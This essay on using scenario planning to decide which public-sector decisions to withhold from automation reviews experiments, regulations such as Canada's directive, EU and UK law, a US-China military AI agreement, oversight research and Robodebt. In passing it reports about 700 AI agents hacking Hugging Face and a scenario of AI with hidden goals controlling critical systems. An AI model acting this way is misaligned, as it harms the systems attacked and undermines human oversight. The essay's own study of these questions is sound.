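*The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* (Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso, 2023) reports an experiment in which 11 employees of a manufacturer and 36 engineering students had ten minutes to choose between two product designs. Everyone did this twice, and the second time about half of them also got two scenarios for each design. Those with scenarios rated themselves slightly better on six of seven aspects of decision-making, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The differences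 on two of the 16 individual questions came close to significance, and chance alone would produce about one that strong.

*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reports much larger changes. The study surveyed 170 people before and after scenario workshops at their workplaces. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for a rational style fell from 3.78 to 2.71, and the score for an intuitive style rose from 2.91 to 4.02. Participants also said they relied more on other people's advice and made fewer snap decisions. In a comparison group of 44 people who did no scenario planning, the rational and intuitive scores hardly changed.

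The changes are so large that they are hard to believe. The rational score depends on whether people say they do things like plan important decisions carefully and double-check their sources, and it seems unlikely that a few workshops made them stop. They may have been describing how they had just behaved in the workshop, or repeating its message that logic alone can't predict the future. The comparison group was not random, and its rational score started much lower, at 2.97. The article also describes its design inconsistently. Its title mentions four companies and its text ten organisations, and it lists the lack of a control group as a limitation but reports results for one.

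Even if the shift toward intuition was real, it could improve decisions or worsen them. Trusting intuition more helps a manager in a field where experience is a reliable guide, but AI in 2031 is probably not such a field.

### When scenarios made things worse

One experiment shows why self-ratings are weak evidence. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the next week's demand and divide a factory's capacity of 750 units among the products. About two thirds of the students also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. In a typical pair, the best case described excellent customer reviews and the worst case described a dispute with an important supplier.

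The researchers had generated the numbers themselves, so they knew the right answer. Demand for every product varied at random around 125 units, with no trend.

| | Average error of forecasts (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
| **No scenarios** | 16.9 | 665 |
| **Mild scenarios** | 24.3 | 628 |
| **Strong scenarios** | 23.4 | 643 |

The best possible production plan would have sold 696 units on average, and ordinary forecasting software had an error of 10.7. The students with scenarios were further from both figures than the students without them. They were also just as overconfident, since nearly everyone in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied.

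The damage seems to have come from how the students combined the scenarios with the charts. People tend to read too much into the latest figure. If demand had just risen, students apparently believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one, and if it had just fallen, they did the opposite. For the steadier products, each extra unit of demand in the last week raised the forecast by about 1.1 units among students without scenarios and 1.5 among those with them.

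Yet the students rated the scenarios about 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. If people can't tell that scenarios have made their forecasts worse, their belief that scenarios improved their decisions is weak evidence that they did.

The experiment was partly unfair to scenarios because its demand figures came from a random formula. The supplier dispute in the story could not affect them, so the best strategy was to ignore the stories. In a real company, a dispute like this might stop production. The forecasts also covered only one week, a period for which most managers would use data rather than scenarios. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, where the questions were about real events, scenario training made people somewhat more accurate.

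### Do companies that use scenarios earn more?

A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that scenarios raised profits, because a successful company can more easily afford planners.

Good management could also cause both. Take 100 invented companies, half of them well run. The well-run ones earn a return of 12% and the others 6%, whether or not they use scenarios. If 40 of the well-run companies and 10 of the others use them, the average return among users is

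(40 × 12% + 10 × 6%) ÷ 50 = 10.8%

and among the rest it is 7.2%. Scenarios appear to add 3.6 percentage points even though they do nothing at all. Comparing companies of the same size and industry would help, but a researcher can't easily measure how well a company is run except by its results.

It is also hard to know what "using scenarios" means. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on its early scenarios. A special issue of *California Management Review*, summarised in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), includes a similar finding for climate scenarios, which the law increasingly requires large companies to produce. Its study of 24 large Australian companies found that many treated the exercise as box-ticking, and only some reported concrete changes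 to their investments, business models or handling of risk. The study relied on the companies' public reports, which may leave out real changes or credit scenarios with decisions that managers had already made.

Another article in the issue describes NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose leaders rejected a set of scenarios in 2006 because they thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. The centre later adopted one of the rejected ideas, which was to bring together commercial and international partners. The scenarios may have prepared people for this, as the article argues, but the centre might have had to change anyway once private companies started flying astronauts.

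Chermack and colleagues, including Schoemaker, write of the "proven advantages" of scenario planning. In 2004, Schoemaker had called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal." There are more experiments now, but "proven" is still too strong.

### Trials and exercises about AI

Much of the recent scenario work on AI consists of tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis and decide what to do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten of them, run at RAND with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance. Their other recommendations depended on a few judgments, such as whether AI makes biological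 threats somewhat worse or changes them completely.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise, played four times, in which participants had to advise the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

These exercises can reveal gaps in a government's plans, which is what RAND wanted from them. They provide less evidence about whether playing improves decisions, since experts on biological weapons might have asked for better surveillance without a game. RAND could have tested this by giving half of the participants an ordinary briefing with the same facts instead, then comparing the two groups' recommendations.

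Two experiments come closer to that design. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), some participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story with AI about how a policy problem, either science funding or cyberattacks on satellites, could affect them personally. Others read a story by an expert, or wrote with the same AI about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The personalised stories made distant risks feel closer. The irrelevant stories served as a placebo, which studies of scenario workshops rarely include, to show how much of any effect came from spending a few minutes with an entertaining AI.

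The other experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 people from a Telegram channel how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI. About half first imagined being the American president during a crisis over a Chinese breakthrough. Imagining this may have raised their estimates of cooperation.

It is too small to settle the question. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of significance, each group needs roughly

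*n* = 16 ÷ *d*²

people, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from each other. *The As-If Machine* aimed for 300 people in each group, enough to detect a *d* of 0.23. With 21 in each group, only an effect of about 0.87 would be likely to show up, and few short texts change people's minds that much. Both experiments measured opinions or feelings, so they can't show whether anyone would choose differently.

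### How to test for better results

Researchers could test whether scenarios improve decisions by teaching a random half of a large group of similar organisations to use them, then comparing the two halves' results five years later. For decisions about AI, however, such a trial could easily give the wrong answer.

Suppose 1,000 benefits agencies take part in a trial of scenarios. Those with scenarios leave final decisions to officials, and the others automate fully. If the chance of capable but insecure AI is 40%, leaving decisions to officials is the better choice, with an expected cost of £6.5 million against £8.9 million. But there is a 60% chance that AI in 2031 won't be both capable and insecure. In that case, the agencies that automated will have saved money, and the trial's results will suggest that scenarios do harm. Adding another 1,000 agencies wouldn't help, because they would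 all experience the same future.

A useful trial therefore needs decisions that depend on many separate events. Farms would be a good choice, because a drought in one region can coincide with a good year in another. A government's farm advisers could invite farmers in 100 regions to a one-day session on what to plant and whether to invest in irrigation. Within each region, they would randomly assign villages to one of three sessions:

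- Farmers work through several scenarios for weather, prices and regulation.
- Farmers study forecasts based on the same information, with probabilities.
- Farmers learn about an unrelated subject, such as machine safety.

Assigning whole villages to each group would limit how much farmers in one group learn from neighbours in another. Before the sessions, the researchers would publish their main measure, which could be each farm's total profit over five years after paying for irrigation and other precautions. They could also record farmers' opinions on the day and what they planted and bought over the next year, then use a computer model to estimate how those choices would perform in a wide range of futures. The trial would cover all four outcomes, and could show whether farmers whose choices did well across the modelled futures also earned more.

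It would have to be large. If scenarios raised profits by 5%, and the profits of similar farms had a standard deviation of 25%, *d* would be 0.2 and each group would need

16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 farms

or 1,200 altogether. The real number would be higher, because farms in the same village have similar luck.

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg objected in 1977 that laboratory experiments remove the complexity that determines how organisations behave. A trial on working farms would avoid much of this problem, but it wouldn't show whether scenarios help a company like Shell, which has used them for decades, or a government making a single decision about AI.

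Researchers could run a cheaper test first by adding one step to the fishery experiment. After each participant chose a strategy, a computer would draw a future at random and calculate the effect on the fish and the income. Thousands of draws would show whether people with scenarios did better on average or only had fewer disasters. Both groups were equally good at finding strategies with a high expected value, so it seems more likely that people with scenarios would have fewer disasters but about the same average.

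## Choosing in advance which decisions to keep from automation

If scenarios mainly help people avoid disasters, they should be most useful for choices that are hard to reverse. Handing decisions to AI is often hard to reverse. An organisation can use scenarios to choose its withheld decisions, which are the ones it resolves in advance not to hand over.

### Why the choice comes early

An agency can easily abandon an AI system in the first few months, while the people who used to do the work are still employed there. Later they retire or find other jobs, and nobody trains successors. The contract with the supplier may run for years, and by the end the supplier may understand the agency's procedures better than the agency does.

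Suppose the benefits agency starts with 54 experienced fraud officers, each of whom can train two new ones a year. (All the agency's figures here are invented.) If it automates their work and changes its mind when 18 are left, those 18 can train 36 others, bringing the agency back to 54 in a year. With 6 left it needs two years, and with 2 left it needs three. Dropping from 6 officers to 2 therefore adds a year to the recovery, as much as dropping from 54 to 18. If the agency automates the work and waits to see how AI turns out, it may have too few officers left to reverse the decision quickly.

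Choosing in advance means the agency decides when it knows least about AI. A list drawn up in 2023 would probably have withheld some work that AI now does well. But wrongly withholding a decision is easier to correct than wrongly delegating one, because the agency can release a withheld decision within months, while taking back a delegated one could take years. Until the agency releases the decision, withholding it costs whatever money the system would have saved, which can be a lot.

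### Automation comes in degrees

The question is usually how much of a decision to automate. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice itself, the paper uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank developed in the 1970s. Here are six of the levels, applied to a payment that looks fraudulent.

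| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An official does everything |
| 4 | The system suggests stopping the payment |
| 5 | The system stops the payment if an official approves |
| 6 | The system stops the payment unless an official objects in time |
| 7 | The system stops the payment and then tells an official |
| 10 | The system decides and acts without involving anyone |

Levels 5 and 6 sound almost the same, and an agency could describe either as keeping a human in charge. But suppose the system flags 200 payments a day and officials have time to check only 100. The other 100 people still get their money at level 5, but at level 6 the system cuts them off without anyone having looked at their cases.

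Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by how it affects the people who work with it, including whether they still understand the situation, become complacent or lose their skills. They then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They start with the people because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An official who used to investigate claims and now approves recommendations has a different job, and may be worse at investigating when the system fails.

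The stages before a final decision can matter as much as the decision. Britain's Home Office used software to sort visa applications into streams, and defended it in a legal challenge as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". According to *When is a decision automated*, the Home Office promised in August 2020 to stop using the tool, before a court could hear the case. If officials review one stream quickly and another with suspicion, the sorting has influenced the decision before any official opens the file.

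A resolution that "humans will decide about fraud" is therefore too vague. The agency should specify the stage and level of automation. For example, it could let the system collect documents and suggest stopping a payment, but require an official to approve the stop.

### Three rules for withholding

Suppose the agency accuses 2,000 people of fraud each year. Its officials are wrong about 60 of them (3%), and a new system would be wrong about 20 (1%). Should the agency let the system make the accusations?

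Some people think an organisation should withhold certain decisions from automation on principle, whatever the error rates. Someone accused of fraud can reasonably expect a person to take responsibility for the accusation, explain it and face consequences if it was reckless. A lower error rate doesn't provide this. I think the political argument is stronger. A minister who wants to cut off the government's opponents needs the help of many officials, and some of them will refuse or call a newspaper. With full automation, the minister may need only one administrator who can change the system's instructions. A very accurate system would make this worse, since it would carry out those instructions accurately.

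Following the principle leads to 40 extra false accusations a year. Those 40 people might well have preferred to have the system decide. This is the best argument for the rival rule, which is to delegate a decision once measurements show that the system makes it better. Officials get tired and have prejudices, and two of them may treat the same case differently. Refusing to use a better system also harms people, although they are harder to identify because nobody knows which 40 the system would have spared.

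The performance rule depends on what the agency can measure. If it checks 3,000 of the system's decisions and finds no serious error, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

An agency that makes 500,000 decisions a year could still be making up to 500 serious errors. The 3,000 decisions also all come from the present, so if nobody has yet learned how to manipulate the system, the test can't show what will happen once somebody does. Officials also tend to make different mistakes, while a system used for every case can make the same mistake in all of them on the same day.

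A third rule is to delegate only decisions that can be reversed, which requires neither the principle nor the measurements. This rule is especially useful because the agency can apply it while knowing very little about AI. The agency is deeply uncertain how accurate AI will be in 2031, but it already knows what happens to someone whose rent money doesn't arrive.

A mistake that is reversible for the agency may not be reversible for the person affected, though. The agency can restore a payment it wrongly stopped, but the claimant may have lost a home by then. Scale matters too, because an office that can correct ten mistakes a week can't correct 50,000. The rule also works poorly when waiting is itself irreversible. If an attacker is copying the agency's records, a system that disconnects the network at once may do far less harm than an official who takes an hour to decide.

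Reversibility is the best first test for a plan that runs to 2031, because it depends least on guesses about AI. For most decisions that the agency could reverse, it can then use measured performance to choose whether to automate. I would keep only a short list of decisions from automation on principle, such as accusing or detaining people, where it matters who holds the power. A long list would make the rule burdensome and tempt managers to find ways around it.

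### Sorting the agency's decisions

An exercise that combines these ideas could take a small team a few days:

1. List the decisions, splitting any that have separate parts.
2. For each one, note who is harmed by an error, whether anyone can undo it, whether someone can check the system's output, and who answers for it.
3. Run the list through the scenarios, asking how much the agency would regret having delegated each decision and how much it would regret having kept it.
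4. Withhold the decisions that the agency would badly regret delegating in at least one plausible future and could not undo.
5. For each decision, name the signpost that would reopen the question and the person who can reopen it.

The team should include someone who speaks for claimants, since managers tend to notice harm to their budget first. Here is the second step for five of the agency's decisions.

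| Decision | Who is harmed by an error | Can anyone undo it? | Can someone check it? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the post | Claimants, through delay | Yes, if the agency keeps scans | Yes, in seconds | Head of the post room |
| Ask for a missing document | Claimants, through delay | Yes, by paying arrears | Yes, in minutes | Claims manager |
| Approve a claim | Taxpayers | Partly, by recovering money | Yes, from the file | Claims manager |
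| Stop a payment | Claimants and their families | The money yes, an eviction no | Often only by calling the claimant | The official who approves it |
| Allege fraud | The accused | Rarely in full | Only by investigating | The official who signs it |

The scenarios make little difference to the first two decisions. If AI turns out to be insecure, somebody might trick the system into misfiling letters, but the agency could sort the scans again. The agency should delegate both decisions, provided sorting only means sending letters to the right team. Marking some letters as suspicious would be a separate decision, as the visa software showed.

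Approving claims is harder. Suppose AI is capable but insecure, and criminals get the system to approve 4,000 false claims worth £500 a month each. If the agency takes two months to notice, it loses

4,000 × £500 × 2 = £4 million

The agency would certainly regret that, but it could survive the loss and recover some of the money. A daily limit on approvals would make the loss smaller. Honest claimants would get their money the same day instead of after three weeks. So the system can approve claims up to the limit, and officials can handle the rest.

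For allegations of fraud, the team could count people falsely accused instead of pounds. The agency makes 6,000 allegations over three years. Suppose that insecure AI would produce 1,380 false ones before anyone stopped it. The table gives the number of false allegations, with the regret in brackets.

| | Capable and secure AI | Capable but insecure AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials decide** | 180 (120) | 180 (0) |
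| **The system decides** | 60 (0) | 1,380 (1,200) |

Delegating has ten times the largest regret of withholding. If *p* is the chance that AI is insecure and these are the only two futures, delegating leads to fewer false allegations on average only when

1,200*p* < 120(1 − *p*)

which means *p* is below about 9%. An agency that had good reason to put *p* at 1% would have a strong case for delegating if it cared only about the total. But withdrawing an allegation doesn't restore a job or a marriage, and few people can honestly tell 5% from 9% for an event like this. The team withholds the decision. It should also publish the figure of 120, so that everyone can see what caution is expected to cost if AI turns out to be secure.

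Stopping a payment fails the same test because of the evictions it can cause, but the team can make part of this decision reversible. It could let the system delay a suspicious payment for two working days, while only an official could stop it. If no official confirms the stop in that time, the money goes out, so a claimant whose case officials are too busy to check is still paid, but late.

The finished list might look like this.

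| Decision | Who decides | Signpost | Who can reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the post | The system | More than 1 letter in 200 reaches the wrong team | Claims manager |
| Ask for a missing document | The system | Complaints double within three months | Claims manager |
| Approve a claim | The system, up to a daily limit | A spot check finds a group of linked false claims | Head of audit |
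| Stop a payment | The system for two days, then an official | Officials confirm nearly every stop for a year and still catch planted errors | Head of appeals |
| Allege fraud | An official | The system outperforms officials for two years, and outside experts fail to manipulate it | The minister, after a public consultation |

Some of these signposts are reasons to return a decision to people, and others are reasons to discuss giving one to the system, but none triggers a change automatically. The head of finance isn't in the last column, because someone whose budget improves with every automated decision would find reasons to reopen the question every year.

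The five answers look tidy because there are so few. A real agency makes hundreds of kinds of decision, so the team would have to group them, and it could easily put a dangerous decision in a group that seems harmless. For example, "correspondence" might include the letter that tells a family its benefits have ended.

### The rules that governments have adopted

The Canadian government has a rule much like the team's fourth step. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* divides decisions by federal institutions into four levels of impact, from Level I, where the effects are usually brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are usually irreversible and perpetual. A system may make decisions at Levels I and II without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Running a Level III system requires approval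 from the head of the department, and running a Level IV system requires approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extends the directive to systems that only assist an officer. A department therefore can't avoid it by having an official make the final decision, and the directive would probably cover software like the British visa tool.

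The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire departments use to determine a system's impact level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Level III starts at 51% of the maximum, or about 86 points.

Questions about the type of decision and its impact, including whether anyone can reverse it, are worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total, which is only enough for Level II. A decision that does the greatest possible and irreversible harm therefore reaches Level III only if the project also scores points for things like its data or its algorithm. Most benefit systems would score such points because they use personal data.

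Safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 60 of the 75 points for measures such as consultation and data quality gets 15% taken off its risk score. This deduction would move a project from 98 points (58%, Level III) to 83.3 points (49%, Level II), where no human has to make the final decision. Good safeguards are a sensible reason to relax the requirements, but they don't change whether a decision can be reversed.

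The strangest instruction is to choose the lowest-scoring answer when the answer is unknown. For a question about risk, this scores an unknown risk as a low one. The benefits team would do the opposite, because if nobody can estimate a harm, that is a reason to keep the decision from automation for now.

Canada developed its rule through open drafting and consultation. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that officials worked on the directive from October 2017 to March 2019, held a workshop with more than 100 participants, and consulted lawyers, academics and the privacy commissioner. They revised it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. For the latest revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the human final decision at the two highest levels and requiring departments to record how often people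 override a system, a record that could serve as a signpost. The proposal left out the existing section on continuity plans for when a system is unavailable. Other policies may cover this, but an agency that wants to be able to return a decision to people needs such a plan.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), the right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that authorise the automation with safeguards. A French law of 1978 had already banned some decisions based only on automated profiles, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. Legislators were concerned mainly with the dignity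 of people judged by computers, and little with accuracy.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, which the EU's highest court narrowed in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a bad score. Schufa could argue that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. As with the visa software, automating the analysis can settle the choice.

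Britain inherited the European rule and has since loosened it. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, organisations now have more freedom to automate decisions, provided that they tell the people affected, let them contest the decision and offer human intervention on request. At the benefits agency, a person may therefore get involved only after a claimant complains, whereas under the old rule a person would normally have decided before the harm occurred. People who have just lost their income are not always able to complain.

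Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. The article doesn't reserve any decisions for people. The design duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. An agency that signs a contract now can't assume that its supplier already meets them.

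The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts eligibility for social benefits among the consequential decisions that organisations increasingly automate. Its May checklist recommends formal and fail-safe oversight where people's rights are at high risk, and lighter methods elsewhere (EDPS, 2026). This risk-based approach resembles Canada's but has no points system.

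California has the clearest example of keeping only the harmful side of a decision from automation. Under a state law that took effect in January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not AI, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Health insurers can still use AI to approve treatment. The bill was sponsored by the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, who understood the danger and also had an interest in keeping the work. The benefits team made the same split, letting the system approve claims and leaving officials to stop payments.

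### A supplier that withholds decisions

The company that makes an AI model can also decide what the model may not do. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the code gives first priority to absolute constraints, such as a ban on helping with weapons that could cause mass harm. The policies of the organisation using the model come next, followed by the individual user's preferences. If a model can't finish a task without breaking a rule, it has to fail the task.

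Most of Microsoft's code for human oversight of AI models concerns the model's general behaviour, such as accepting correction and shutdown, and has little to do with particular decisions. But one planned test comes close to keeping a decision from automation. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), it checks whether a model refuses to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Another checks whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without reversing completed steps on its own initiative. This is sensible to test because reversing steps can also do damage.

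An agency shouldn't treat such a code as a substitute for its own list. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it to train its models, and the example tests are artificial conversations that one of its models wrote. A supplier also can't know that a late payment means eviction for one claimant and a minor nuisance for another. The rules would also change if the agency changed supplier.

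The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Microsoft spent five to six months on the draft, consulted experts and then asked for public comments over six weeks. To explain the urgency, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, pointed to what he called a warning shot in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

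### Lists that came from scenarios

None of these rules is known to have come from a scenario exercise. Few, if any, organisations appear to have published a list of decisions they keep from automation and explained how scenarios led to it.

Britain's Government Office for Science reports that government departments have used its AI scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI, but this describes policies in general. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Global Government Forum, 2026) lists the six things the office recommends departments do with the scenarios, such as considering whether a proposal makes some futures more likely. None of the six is to ask which decisions a department should keep for people. Adding that question would take one more line, and two of the scenarios give departments reason to ask it. In Transformation Economy, firms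 push people out of most tasks, and in Take-Off, AI with hidden goals controls critical systems.

Canada came close to using scenarios at least once. In February 2018 officials discussed the design of the directive at a session with Policy Horizons, the government's foresight organisation, but the public record doesn't mention scenarios. During the latest review, the non-profit AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommended scenario planning, along with continuous monitoring and safety requirements like those for aviation and nuclear power. The Government of Canada lists better transparency, testing and senior accountability among the main changes it made in June 2025, but not scenario planning.

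Departments may have run the five-step exercise privately, since few governments publish their stress tests, but it has no public track record. Consultation and legislation, by contrast, have produced rules that now apply to millions of people. Those rules mostly respond to harm that somebody had already noticed or feared, such as computer profiles in the 1970s or a hack in July 2026. Scenarios could help departments consider harm that hasn't happened yet. For example, the Canadian questionnaire covers whether a decision can be reversed for the client, but its published list of risk areas doesn't include whether, in five years, the department will still employ anyone who knows how to make that decision.

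## Whether limits on automation hold

An agency can keep in force a list of decisions that the system must not make and still lose control of them, because its officials may come to approve whatever the system proposes. It may also openly drop a limit when it is short of money or a competitor is moving faster.

### Signing without checking

Many governments rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely.

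Green objects that most research suggests people can't do what these policies ask. They often accept a system's advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override algorithms that assess defendants, they often do so to jail people the algorithm recommended releasing. There are exceptions, such as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also worries that a rule requiring oversight makes agencies feel safe using a bad system and lets managers and suppliers blame the official who signed off.

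Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. Participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. If an agency's officials can accept a suggestion with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, the agency should expect them to correct fewer errors.

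Most of this research predates AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic tests caught in two others, and had a defect that the tests missed in the remaining two. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

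| Situation | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a usable result | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Last three tasks, after seeing how the first three turned out | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Directly after a task with a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Participants missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. An agency therefore can't use its officials' stated confidence to judge whether they catch mistakes. Asking how thoroughly they checked might help a little, since participants rated their thoroughness 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

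The 39% is a poor guide to how often benefits officials would catch a mistake. The figure varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the participants had less at stake than an official who signs an accusation of fraud. But two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, which gave participants reason to stay alert. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, officials will see long runs of correct answers. One person interviewed for the study said they became "mindless" once the AI seemed to be doing a good job.

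Over several years, the officials may also lose the ability to check. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents raise an old problem in automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get at stepping in. They describe "approval fatigue", where people confirm so many requests that they stop reading them. They also describe experienced developers who assume that code is right if it passes its tests. Finally, they point to a possible feedback loop, in which an AI company trains its next model on users' approvals and careless approvals teach that model to repeat earlier mistakes.

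### Giving way to cost and competition

Two scenarios from Britain's Government Office for Science, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, assume equally capable AI, but people stay involved in most tasks only in the first. In Transformation Economy, AI workers cost far less than employees. Firms that are slow to adopt them lose business to firms built around AI, so others accept the legal risks and adopt them too. People still give final approval to high-level strategy, but this limit is weakening because they override the AI less and less.

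The Augmented Growth scenario is less reassuring than it looks. A shortage of computing power helps to keep people involved, but it lasts only until there are enough data centres and power stations. The office warns that the social and legal reasons for keeping people involved may also stop applying to many jobs after 2030. Even before then, many workers have weaker skills and struggle when the AI fails.

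The pressure affects even firms that would all prefer to keep the limit. Suppose two insurers each have a person review every claim that the system would refuse. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of pounds, again with invented figures.

| | B keeps the review | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the review** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 13 |
| **A drops it** | A 13, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

A earns more by dropping the review whether B keeps it (13 instead of 10) or drops it (8 instead of 6). B faces the same choice, so both drop it. Each then earns 8, less than the 10 they would earn if both kept it, because they pass the savings on to customers in a price war and pay more compensation for wrongful refusals. A law that requires both to keep the review, like California's rule on denying medical care, leaves each with 10. A promise between the two would work only if each could see whether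 the other was keeping it.

### Human control of military decisions

The United States and China have a similar problem because no government above them can make the law. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, a broader and vaguer aim.

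Bessent described the limit both as human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI and as involving a human before any "major military operation". If a general orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets, the attack meets the second description but not the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

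An earlier agreement was narrower and easier to keep. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Biden, Xi Agree They Won’t Give AI Control Over Nuclear Weapons* (2024). The White House said at the time that neither country had been about to do so, so neither gave up anything it wanted. A limit on automating ordinary military decisions would slow both sides down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their adversaries. In September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quoted Trump as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

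Liao supports the agreement. He thinks unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI mistake could start, escalate or prolong a war. Writing them would help both governments choose between Bessent's two versions, because a scenario in which drones hit the wrong target would show whether a human order at the start of the operation had been enough.

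### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a harmful decision to save money. The Department of Human Services used it to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

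The method was simple arithmetic, with no AI. The department took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this assumes people on benefits have stable earnings, which many don't.

Take an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar that someone earns above A$300. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full A$500. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her average over the year is A$1,000, so the system concludes that she was entitled to only

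A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$300) = A$150

in each fortnight on benefits. It demands 13 × A$350 = A$4,550 from someone who owes nothing.

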